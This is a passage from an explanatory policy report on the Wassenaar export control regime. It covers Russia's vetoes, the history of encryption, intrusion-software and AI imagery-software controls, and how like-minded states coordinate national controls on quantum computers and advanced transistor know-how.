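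These accounts all come from Western governments or people who rely on them, but they are fairly convincing about the main point. A growing number of states, and the EU, have since adopted controls on items they discussed at Wassenaar, which they would be unlikely to do if they had opposed the proposals themselves.

Russia doesn't seem to have publicly explained its individual vetoes. According to CSIS, Russia generally aims to keep the Arrangement from being used against it and to block proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. Russia might well see a new entry on quantum computers as directed against it, since many other members are already trying to cut off its supply of advanced technology.

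In a statement published in July by the OSCE (2026), the European security organisation, Russia cited international principles of responsible export control to criticise the countries arming Ukraine. It complained that Czech defence exports had risen from €0.6 billion in 2021 to €4.1 billion in 2025. This argument about weapons doesn't explain why Russia would object to controls on quantum technology.

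Russia has also disrupted the three export control regimes it belongs to: Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia prevented agreement on chairs and public statements, and seemed willing to accept only a few countries as chair. Wassenaar has been disrupted less than the others. The missile and nuclear groups failed to agree on a public statement in both 2022 and 2023, while Wassenaar's chair issued one each year. Italy, Japan and South Korea, all US allies, have since chaired its plenary in turn.

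Russia has had more success keeping new members out. Montenegro, a NATO member, began its bid about ten years ago. It meets all the conditions, and Russia has been obstructing new admissions "for some time", according to a government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), which republished a Radio Free Europe report. The Russian embassy did not answer the broadcaster's questions.

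The evidence on the other applicants is less clear. The European Commission says that one participating country has blocked Albania's accession, but does not say which. A military analyst told Radio Free Europe that Serbia is waiting too. Serbia has much warmer relations with Moscow, so hostility between Russia and an applicant may not explain every delay. Admissions were also rare before the war. Mexico joined in 2012 and India in 2017, and no country has joined since.

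### What members still agree on

Russia has not stopped the lists from changing. In 2022 members adopted new controls related to supersonic flight and submarine propulsion. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components and updated those on high-performance electronics. Russia was present for these decisions, so it evidently doesn't object to every new control, even in electronics.

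The changes in December 2025 were more modest. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates and clarifications to entries on:

- lasers, including types that carmakers, shipbuilders and aerospace companies often use
- imaging sensors and cameras
- ceramic composite materials
- seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders

Members also removed entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems, because they no longer thought these had military significance. The statement mentions no new controls on AI, quantum computing or chipmaking.

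This work has practical value. A laser manufacturer in Germany benefits if German, Japanese and American officials use the same definition of a controlled laser, and an exporter of harmless temperature sensors no longer needs a licence. Imaging sensors and ceramic composites also have military uses. But the changes are mostly adjustments to controls that members accepted long ago. AI know-how would be a new subject, and controlling it would require a new definition as well as every member's consent.

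The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, when members planned to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome appears to have been public by 5 December. In late November, the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the lists members agreed in December 2025.

### Why members can't expel Russia

Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. CSIS explains that expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia, which would not vote for its own removal. Russia is also unlikely to leave, because membership gives it international status and a veto.

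In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would either exclude Russia or carry on without it. CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members and produce a "minus several". Wassenaar's members include India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa, which do not always side with the United States and its closest allies in disputes with Moscow.

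The other 41 members could leave and found a new body, since no treaty binds them to this one. But many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists, so a country that left might have to rewrite its regulations. The new body would also need a decision rule. Under consensus, any member could block proposals as Russia does now, while majority voting would require governments to accept controls they had voted against.

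### Would the lists be very different without Russia?

Russia is probably the main obstacle to the quantum proposals. Many of the other members already have similar controls, so the proposals would have a good chance of passing if Russia left. It is much less clear that its departure would lead to a control on AI know-how.

Wassenaar was slow before 2022. Even an uncontroversial change took at least a year, and CSIS says that adding a new technology can take up to three. Brockmann and Héau note that members had discussed several key emerging technologies for years without agreeing on controls, partly because a new entry could be out of date by the time everyone accepted it. Covid caused a longer stoppage than Russia has. Members cancelled every meeting planned for 2020, kept the 2019 lists in force and did not hold another plenary until late 2022, although they agreed some updates in 2021.

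Russia is also not the first member to use the veto for political reasons. *Revising Export Control Lists* reports that several states had blocked every list change in a given year to make a larger political point. It doesn't name them, but it was published years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Members have also disagreed about China from the start. William Reinsch, who later co-wrote the CSIS analysis, was in charge of US export administration in 2000. He told a Senate hearing that year that Wassenaar's most advanced industrial economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat", according to the South China Morning Post. Some members wanted China to join. Their views have since changed, and several European governments now restrict exports of quantum and chipmaking technology. But CSIS found in 2024 that European allies were still wary of controls that explicitly targeted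 China, because of the risk to their trade and investment.

A control on AI know-how would raise this disagreement directly. The United States would want one mainly to slow China's AI development, but the Initial Elements say that the Arrangement is not directed against any state. The United States could argue that the control would prevent dangerous military build-ups. That argument would be reasonable for some uses of AI, but harder to make for a method that cuts the cost of training a general-purpose model.

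Brockmann and Héau observe that critics who call Wassenaar ineffective tend to judge it by national security and geopolitical competition rather than by its own aim of international stability. György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, told an arms trade conference in August that its purpose "was – and still is" to prevent destabilising accumulations (*General Debate Statement*, 2026). He could be expected to defend the organisation, but he described its founding document accurately. Even if Wassenaar does what its members created it to do, it may still be the wrong place to coordinate a technology race.

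### Could China join?

Chinese membership has also come up again in the anniversary year. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post in February 2026 that China had never applied. An application would need the consent of all 42 members, and the United States and Japan might strongly oppose it.

China held five rounds of talks with the Arrangement, the last in 2008, and has used the Wassenaar lists for some of its own controls, including those on drones. But it also has reasons not to apply for membership. It sought to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and did not get in. In 2022 its foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing regimes into a new COCOM.

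If China joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, it could veto any entry on AI know-how. Its technology can affect the lists even while it remains outside, because members may relax or remove a control once an item is widely available from non-member countries.

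## What happened when software and AI were brought to Wassenaar?

Most entries on the Wassenaar lists cover physical goods, such as lasers, sensors and machine tools, but a few cover things that people can email, such as software and technical know-how. Members agreed to limit exports of encryption software in 1998 and of the know-how behind hacking tools in 2013. In 2020 the United States asked them to add a type of AI software. The main encryption limit lasted two years, the United States took more than eight years to apply the hacking limit, and members apparently never agreed to the AI proposal.

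### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers. The rules also treated code on a disk differently from the same code in a printed book. In 1997, supporters of the encryption program PGP sent its source code as books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

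In December 1998 the 33 states that then belonged to Wassenaar agreed common limits on the encryption that could be exported without a licence. Products using symmetric encryption, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles a message, needed no licence if their keys were no longer than 56 bits. The limit for mass-market products, such as software sold in shops, was 64 bits. This relaxed the rules for weaker specialised products but tightened them for mass-market software, which Wassenaar had exempted whatever its key length. American negotiators had pushed for the change because American companies complained that their foreign competitors had more freedom.

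The 56-bit limit was out of date when members agreed to it. Five months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Banks concerned about security already wanted stronger encryption.

A foreign buyer could get strong encryption from many countries. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey of foreign encryption products. They counted 805, made in 35 countries outside the United States, which was 149 more than they had found eighteen months earlier. Of these, 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES and IDEA, whose keys are much longer than the Wassenaar limits. They also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in at least 67 countries. Some of the survey's authors worked for Network Associates,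 which sold PGP and stood to gain from looser rules, and a count of products doesn't measure how many people used them. But a foreign buyer needed far fewer than 167 strong products to choose from.

Outside the United States, Britain made the most encryption products, followed by Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. All of these except Israel belonged to Wassenaar, so much of the foreign competition came from countries that had accepted the same limits as the United States. Members could still license exports generously. In June 1999 the German government said it would not restrict the availability of strong encryption and wanted German manufacturers to become more competitive. Later that year its economics ministry agreed to fund GNU Privacy Guard, a free program with strong encryption. Wassenaar's rules exempted software in the public domain, so anyone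 could download the program.

The United States gave up most of its own restrictions in January 2000. Companies could export "retail" encryption products of any key length to almost any buyer, including those in China, after a single technical review. Embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea were the main exception. People who published encryption source code online only had to send the government a copy or the web address.

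Foreign competition was only one of the reasons. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on encryption source code violated freedom of speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Software companies also had strong support in Congress. A control on the San Francisco laboratory's memo could face the same constitutional objection, because the memo is ten pages of prose.

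Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption products in December 2000. The controls no longer keep strong encryption from ordinary buyers. Members kept other encryption on the list and were still clarifying those entries in 2023, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). Many companies still have to check whether their products qualify for an exemption.

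### Intrusion software

During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists and journalists discovered that governments in the Middle East and North Africa had bought surveillance products from European companies. Britain and France proposed new controls in response, and Wassenaar's members had approved them by 4 December 2013. The members seem to have treated these controls as routine technical work. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) shows that the same round of amendments included a new definition of "tape-laying machines".

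The British proposal introduced the term "intrusion software". This is software that avoids detection by a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then extracts data, alters data, or changes how a program runs so that it executes outside instructions. Members listed the systems and software used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself. Doing so might have made an unwitting exporter of anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop.

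The technology entry is probably the closest Wassenaar has come to controlling research know-how in computing. It covered an explanation of how to break into a device, even if the person explaining sent no code.

Security researchers objected that the controls covered know-how they needed to protect people. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American company's phone, writes a short program that exploits it to prove that it is serious, and emails the company an explanation. On a plain reading, that explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to California is an export. Published information is exempt, so the researcher could lawfully publish the flaw where anyone, including criminals, could read about it, but would need a licence to report it privately to the manufacturer.

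The EU added the entry to its own list, effective 31 December 2014, and its security industry complained but kept working. In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for every country except Canada. Google said that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its security staff work in many countries and are in constant contact. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and agreed to rewrite the proposal. In Japan, which had adopted the entry, Hewlett-Packard cited legal uncertainty when it withdrew that autumn as sponsor of a contest for finding flaws in phones.

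By then the American government had decided that the Wassenaar text was the problem. It had agreed to the text in 2013, and changing it required another consensus. In 2016, members did not agree to the main changes it wanted. In December 2017, they exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" (telling those responsible about a flaw) or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack), and excluded ordinary software updates. Technology companies welcomed the revisions but wanted more, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Revisions to Wassenaar cyber export-control agreement gain industry support*.

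The American rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than seven years after the European one, with a licence exception for most ordinary security work. The United States, not Russia, was responsible for the delay. It had agreed to a text without consulting enough of the people who would have to follow it, and then spent years fixing the problems this caused.

Countries that adopted the entry promptly also applied it differently. In 2015 Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad licence to export to dozens of countries, then withdrew it the next year. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without the licence that EU rules required. Wassenaar has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), so it could not overrule Italy or make the United States act faster.

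The German case is the best evidence that the entry was worth having. Without it, prosecutors might have had no offence to charge. But spyware is a product with a customer, a price and a contract, so investigators have records to look for. There is much less evidence that the technology entry has stopped anyone from explaining how to hack a phone.

### An AI control with four conditions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the US Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies". That November, BIS asked for comments on a long list of candidates, including neural networks, computer vision and natural language processing, but the AI control that followed was much narrower.

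On 6 January 2020 BIS began to require a licence to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, to any country except Canada. The software had to be "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that recognises patterns in images. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) set four conditions, and a program needed a licence only if it met all of them:

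1. It has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to give the program positive and negative samples.
2. It reduces variation among the positive samples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the neural network on both kinds of sample to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of objects in the imagery.

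An intelligence analyst might use such a program to look for missile launchers, first marking some launchers and some similar-looking lorries on photographs. The program turns and resizes the launchers until they all match, so that the network doesn't treat launchers facing north and east as different objects. It then trains the network and searches thousands of other photographs. The conditions also covered "point clouds", sets of measured points that describe the shape of a surface.

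As Wassenaar's guidelines call for, BIS had described what the software does instead of what the buyer plans to do with it. But a precisely worded control is easy to avoid. A program with every listed feature except a graphical interface would have fallen outside the entry, even though a trained analyst could have used it with typed commands.

The four conditions read as if they describe one existing product, and they may. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020), the software was apparently classified as EAR99, which ordinarily requires no export license, until the government reviewed it after a request for an official classification. If so, the control began because officials noticed a particular program rather than as part of a plan for AI.

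The entry covered software but not AI know-how. BIS gave the software the code 0D521, and its table lists nothing under 0E521, the equivalent code for technology. An American engineer would have needed a licence to send the program to a customer in Berlin, but 0D521 did not restrict a memo explaining how to write a similar program. The law firm WSGR's *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export, Including to Foreign National Employees* (2020) warned that an American company could need a licence to show the source code to some of its own foreign staff.

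### How the temporary procedure works

Codes ending in 521 belong to the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary codes that BIS created in April 2012. The Y stands for any letter from A to E. The Commerce Department can use the series if the Defense and State Departments agree that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control.

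The procedure let BIS issue the imagery rule without publishing a draft or waiting for comments, so the licence requirement applied from the day the rule appeared. Officials considered applications case by case, and the only licence exception was for certain exports by or to the US government.

In return, a 0Y521 classification lasts only one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, but only if the US government has proposed the control to the relevant international regime, in this case Wassenaar. To extend it beyond three years, the head of BIS must personally decide that doing so is in the US national security or foreign policy interest, and BIS must publish the decision. If BIS neither extends the classification nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

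The procedure gives Wassenaar up to three years to make an American control multilateral, which is about as long as it can spend on a difficult proposal in normal times.

### Objections to the imagery control

Critics had until 6 March 2020 to comment. SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, complained that BIS had not defined several key terms, including "geospatial imagery" and "rotational normalization". SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a self-driving car, which collects images and point clouds of the streets around it that could count as geospatial because they have locations attached. SPIE thought BIS probably meant only images from satellites, aircraft and drones, but worried that a later official might read the rule differently. It was also unclear how the rule applied to newer neural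 networks that are designed to handle rotation without a separate step to turn the samples.

The Internet Association (2020), a lobby group for American internet companies, went further and said that the rule covered "widely available machine learning applications" with no connection to national security. It argued that the rule would help foreign companies overtake American ones. This criticism seems exaggerated, since the rule applied only when four conditions were all met, but it would be less so if officials had adopted the broad reading that SPIE feared.

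SPIE's most serious objection for Wassenaar's purposes was about foreign availability. SPIE said there was evidence that countries outside the Arrangement were making progress in this field and might already have passed the level the entry described. It did not name the countries, but China is the obvious candidate. If SPIE was right, a common control would have put companies in 42 countries at a disadvantage without keeping the software from anyone who could buy the Chinese version. The law firm Akin Gump had encouraged machine learning experts to send BIS evidence on foreign availability in *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020).

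The timing made it hard to use such advice. Wassenaar members normally submit proposals in early March, so if the United States followed the usual calendar, its officials had to finish their text at about the time the comments arrived. The intrusion software dispute had already shown how much trouble it causes to consult experts after settling the wording.

### Three years at Wassenaar

The United States submitted its proposal in 2020, within the first year of the control. Covid then stopped Wassenaar from meeting, so the regime "did not consider acceptance of the proposal", according to BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). BIS therefore extended the classification for a year on 6 January 2021, the day it would have expired.

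Wassenaar held only limited discussions in 2021, which did not leave enough time for the proposal. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control again, to 6 January 2023. BIS said that the United States would continue to pursue the proposal in 2022.

The pandemic only partly explains the result for 2021, because members agreed to control other software that year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) includes a new entry for electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new kind that manufacturers were adopting for the most advanced chips. The United States added the entry to its own regulations in August 2022, about eight months after the agreement.

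ECAD software is as easy to copy as imagery software, but it differs in ways that probably helped. A few companies dominate the market, and most of them are American or have their main operations in the United States, so a buyer who can't get a licence has few good alternatives. A chip designer also needs regular updates and technical support, which a pirated copy doesn't provide. The software is also for a specific kind of transistor, which engineers can define. Imagery software, by contrast, had many potential suppliers, because any competent group of AI researchers could write a version.

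Members also agreed to control know-how itself during these years. In 2021 they added technology for "pressure gain combustion", a way of getting more power from an engine, in an entry that expires after three years unless they renew it. In 2022 they added technology for supersonic flight. Both entries cover know-how for building large machines, and few organisations can use it without factories and test equipment. An expiry date might also suit an AI entry because it would force members to review a fast-moving subject, but one reluctant member could then end the control by refusing to renew it.

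The last chance to add imagery software to the Wassenaar list was the plenary that ended on 1 December 2022, five weeks before the American control was due to expire. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) does not list imagery software among the new controls, but it gives only examples. *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023* goes through the changes to the EU list entry by entry, following the regimes' decisions of 2022, and has no entry for imagery software either. The changes to the computer category were mostly editorial, but one relaxed a control by raising the performance threshold for certain software and technology from 15 to 24 "weighted teraflops", a measure of computing speed.

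The chair's statements for 2023 and 2025 don't mention AI software. Members therefore did not accept the proposal within the three years the American procedure allowed, and there is no sign that they have accepted it since.

### Did the American control lapse?

The control almost certainly lapsed on 6 January 2023. BIS would have had to publish any further extension and change the date in its table. A June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gives that end date, and its list of amendments stops in January 2022. BIS doesn't seem to have announced the control's end or moved the software to a permanent entry. The software would then have returned to EAR99, apparently its original classification.

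The table could mislead an exporter, because it still describes the software and its four conditions as though they applied. BIS evidently doesn't remove old entries very often. The only other item in the table, an epoxy that hides components from X-ray inspection, has an end date of November 2016.

No government has publicly explained why the proposal failed. Russia may have objected, since it invaded Ukraine in the first full year of talks. But some evidence suggests that Russia was not the only obstacle. SIPRI has reported that when Russia blocked other proposals, a growing number of states adopted the controls anyway. No other country appears to have done this for imagery software, which suggests that few governments wanted the control much.

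The United States didn't seem to want the control much by the end either. The head of BIS could have kept it in force without Wassenaar's consent by finding that it served national security, but did not. BIS was willing to act alone at the time, having imposed sweeping controls on chips for China in October 2022.

In October 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which recognises images without the convolutional design that the entry named. A program that trained a vision transformer could do the same job for the missile analyst and fall outside the entry. A developer could therefore avoid the definition less than a year after BIS wrote it in December 2019, and before Wassenaar had held a meeting about it.

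### The same procedure for a training method

If BIS used code 0E521 to control the San Francisco laboratory's training method in January 2027, exporting the memo would immediately require a licence. With two extensions, the control could last until January 2030. Rivals could probably match the method through ordinary progress in about thirteen months, so the temporary control alone could outlast the secret's value. An agreement at Wassenaar would probably come too late to help, even if no member objected.

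The laboratory might also object to the proposal itself. To extend the control beyond the first year, the United States would have to describe the method, with a technical justification, to Wassenaar's members, including Russia. BIS would also have to publish an entry specifying what needed a licence. This mattered less for imagery software, because the four conditions described a kind of product that already existed. A training method can be valuable mainly because nobody else has thought of it, and a competent rival might learn most of the idea from a regulation precise enough to enforce.

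## How do like-minded states adopt controls without Wassenaar's consent?

A Wassenaar member does not need the other members' consent to control items that are not on the common lists. If Russia blocks an entry on quantum computers, Britain and Japan can each put the rejected wording into their own law. Officials and lawyers call this approach "Wassenaar minus one", although Russia is still a member and some of the other 41 have not joined in. The law firm Covington uses the name for the United States and partners including Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Italy.

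Like-minded governments agree in private on the wording of an entry, and each adds it to its national control list by its own procedure. The group has no treaty, secretariat or official list of members. A government can then waive or ease its licence requirement for exports to the others. If Japan has the same entry as the United States, for example, a buyer in Tokyo needs a Japanese licence to resell the item to Shanghai, so the US government has less reason to check the sale to Tokyo.

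Governments have mostly presented these controls as a way to repair Wassenaar. CSIS quotes Britain as wanting to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system" and Japan as wanting to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway said that effective control depends on as many countries as possible introducing the same rules.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A large and reliable enough machine could break some widely used encryption, but no machine known in 2024 came close.

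Spain was the first to add quantum computers to its export control list, in May 2023. France followed on 2 February 2024, Britain on 11 March, Canada on 19 June, the United States on 6 September and Japan on 8 September, according to CSIS. Some of these dates are when a government issued its rule, and others are when the rule took effect.

The entries use the same two measurements: the number of physical qubits that are fully controlled, connected and working, and the "C-NOT error", which is how often a basic operation on two qubits goes wrong.

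| Working physical qubits | A licence is needed if the C-NOT error is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The controls include error limits because a machine with many unreliable qubits may be less useful than one with fewer good ones. Because the limits change in steps, they produce some odd results. For example, a 99-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.05% needs no licence, but a 100-qubit machine with the same error rate does.

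Several governments are very unlikely to have arrived at this table independently. New Scientist reported in July 2024 that countries including Britain, France and Spain had adopted identical limits without publishing the scientific reasons for them. When the magazine requested the reasons under freedom of information law, the British government refused on national security grounds.

The lowest limit, 34 qubits, is especially hard to explain. To simulate a quantum computer exactly, an ordinary computer may have to store 2^n numbers, where n is the number of qubits. At 16 bytes per number, 34 qubits take about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server, while 50 qubits take about 18 petabytes. Officials may have set the limit just before the point where simulation becomes impractical. A manufacturer that doesn't know their reason can't judge whether the limit should rise as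 quantum computers improve, or give officials useful evidence that it should.

### Know-how for making advanced transistors

The same group of states also listed know-how for making a new kind of transistor, the gate all-around field-effect transistor (GAAFET). A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, so less current leaks when the switch is off and manufacturers can make the transistor smaller. Wassenaar's members had listed software for designing chips with these transistors in 2021, but not the know-how for making them.

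The American entry, ECCN 3E905, covers technology for developing or producing chips that use GAAFETs. According to Covington, this includes "process recipes", the detailed instructions for making the chip. It doesn't include the file that describes a chip's physical layout, or the tools for producing that file. A chip designer can therefore send a layout to a foreign factory without a licence under this entry, but a manufacturer can't freely send its recipe.

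Unlike the quantum entry, this one has no performance threshold. It covers a recipe because of the transistor's structure, whatever the finished chip's speed. The entry won't go out of date merely because chips improve, although a manufacturer could escape it by moving to a different structure. The General Technology Note still applies, so a licensing officer would have to separate the know-how peculiarly responsible for the all-around gate from what any experienced chipmaker knows.

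A process recipe, like the San Francisco laboratory's memo, is a set of instructions that a company keeps secret and an employee could email or explain. The transistor entry therefore shows that a group of states can agree to control this kind of knowledge without Wassenaar, at least when the knowledge is for making a well-defined physical product.

### The American rule of September 2024

The United States put its controls on quantum computers and GAAFET know-how into one rule, which took effect on 6 September 2024. BIS (2024) described the rule's contents as "the product of extensive discussions with international partners". The rule also covers some advanced chipmaking equipment and machines that print metal parts, along with related software and technology. Covington counts 18 new entries and nine revised ones.

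Most of the new entries have numbers in the 900s, such as 4A906 for quantum computers. BIS reserved 900 to 979 for controls that it and its partners adopt outside the formal regimes, so that exporters can tell them apart from Wassenaar entries.

Exporters need a licence to send these items to any country. Mayer Brown's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* (2024) points out that this includes Canada, Britain and Australia, which American controls often exempt. BIS then created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which removes the need to apply for a licence if the destination has an equivalent control on the same item. BIS keeps a table of eligible items and countries on its website.

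Suppose an American company wants to sell a quantum computer listed under 4A906. The table includes Canada for that entry, so the company can ship there without applying for a license. Brazil isn't in the table, so the company has to apply, and BIS will consider the sale case by case. If a Wassenaar member such as Turkey is missing from the table, the company also has to apply, but BIS will normally approve. It will normally deny an application for China.

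Allies thus have some reason to copy the American list. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presents the exception as a way for countries to remove the need for licence applications and encourage innovation among themselves. But the pressure is mild, because an ally that does nothing can still expect its buyers to get their licences after some paperwork and delay.

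The arrangement is less mutual than its name suggests, because BIS alone decides whether another country's control is equivalent, and the exception doesn't depend on what that country requires for exports to the United States. The EU has a comparable general authorisation for exporting most items on its list to a few close partners, including the United States, Japan and Britain. It names the countries directly and doesn't require them to have a matching control for each item.

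BIS has not given up on Wassenaar, and acknowledged in the rule that the Export Control Reform Act requires the United States to propose these technologies to the relevant regime. It controlled the items for reasons of "regional stability" as well as national security. Covington suggests that BIS did this to bring them within the "critical technologies" that the US investment committee reviews.

### What the rule does about foreign employees

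A normal licence requirement for GAAFET or quantum know-how would also have applied to conversations with foreign staff in the United States, which count as deemed exports. BIS thought this could do serious damage. It wrote that foreign expertise was "particularly necessary" in quantum computing, where researchers worldwide build on each other's work and too few people are qualified.

BIS therefore made several exemptions, which depend on the technology and the employee's nationality and hiring date. The table shows how the rule treats employees from India and China. India represents most countries, and China represents those that BIS treats as a national security concern or that are under a US arms embargo.

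| Know-how | Indian colleague | Chinese colleague already employed on 6 September 2024 | Chinese colleague hired later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain dry-etching equipment, used in chipmaking | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Quantum computing | No licence | No licence | General licence, with annual reports |
| GAAFET production | No licence | General licence, with annual reports | Individual licence |

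A general licence is a standing permission, so the employer doesn't have to apply, but it must send BIS an annual report identifying the foreign employees and the technology they received. Covington notes that the first reports were due on 5 November 2024, only 60 days after the rule appeared. People on the government's restricted lists don't qualify for these exemptions.

Existing staff can also learn future versions of the same technology. Without this permission, a Chinese engineer could have kept working on the current manufacturing process but not on its replacement, and would soon have had little work left.

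A report gives the American authorities a record of who knows what, which may help an investigation. It also helps them see how much the industry depends on Chinese staff before they decide whether to restrict those workers. BIS asked for comments on what would happen if it removed the general licence for quantum know-how. A report doesn't prevent a transfer, since a Chinese physicist at an American quantum company can still learn its methods and later return to Beijing.

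BIS would face a similar choice if it listed the training method. Under the quantum model, the San Francisco laboratory could go on hiring Chinese researchers but would have to report them. Under the GAAFET model, it could keep its current Chinese staff on the project but would need a licence before explaining the method to a new Chinese employee. The GAAFET model would control more of the know-how, but it would also be more likely to drive away people the laboratory needs.

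### Which countries the United States recognises

The group grew quickly at first. BIS recognised controls in eight countries on the day of the rule. On 17 September 2024 it added Denmark and Finland and extended Japan's eligibility, nine days after Japan's new controls took effect. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists 14 partners as of 2 December 2024. Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every item. Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Slovenia and Spain qualified for some. BIS may have added others since.

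The next table compares the five foreign countries in the quantum case. A "no" means BIS had not recognised an equivalent control, either because the country had none or its version differed.

| Country | First listed quantum computers | Quantum computers | GAAFET know-how | Cryogenic cooling systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | May 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | February 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
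| United Kingdom | March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | June 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |

Many quantum computers must be cooled to near absolute zero. An American company could send a complete quantum computer to Japan under the exception but would need a licence to sell a listed cooling system separately. All 14 partners qualified for quantum computers and 13 for GAAFET know-how, but only five for the special materials used to make qubits.

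South Korea and Taiwan, home to Samsung and TSMC, the leading makers of advanced chips outside the United States, are the most important countries missing from the December 2024 table, so the exception doesn't cover them. A worldwide licence requirement could have interrupted American companies' work with both. BIS avoided this with another general licence, which covers GAAFET know-how going to companies in certain friendly countries if the work began by 6 September 2024.

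The regulation also refers to a dated version of the table, so in October 2024 BIS had to publish a formal notice, *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), to replace the first version with that of 17 September. In April 2025, BIS's *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024) still referred to the September version, which predates the recognition of Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia. A cautious exporter might have wondered whether it could rely on the newer table.

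### How the EU changed its common list

EU member states share one list of dual-use items, Annex I of the dual-use regulation. Until 2025 the European Commission updated it each year with whatever Wassenaar and the other regimes had agreed, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar also kept an item off the EU list.

Member states could still act alone. Article 9 of the regulation allows a government to keep a national list for reasons of public security or human rights, as Spain and France did. The Commission then publishes the national lists together. Article 10 allows another member state to require a licence for an item on one of these lists, even if it has no list of its own. It must first inform the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

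National controls worked poorly in the EU's single market. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, warned in 2024 that goods controlled in one member state could move freely to another and leave the EU from there, according to CSIS. There were also long delays between countries. MAQS's *Export control update October 2025* (2025) reports that Sweden introduced its first national list, covering quantum computers and AI chips, on 1 November 2025. That was about two and a half years after Spain acted.

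Industry groups mostly wanted more coordination but disagreed about how to get it. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents German and other European engineering companies, asked Wassenaar's members to carry out the proposals they had discussed, regardless of what Russia did. Two Swedish associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said smaller companies had difficulty with conflicting national rules.

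In a white paper on 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed adding items to the common list when most of a regime's members supported them but a few had blocked them. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* explains that the white paper identified a delegated act under Article 17 as a possible way to do this. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have two months to object but can't amend it.

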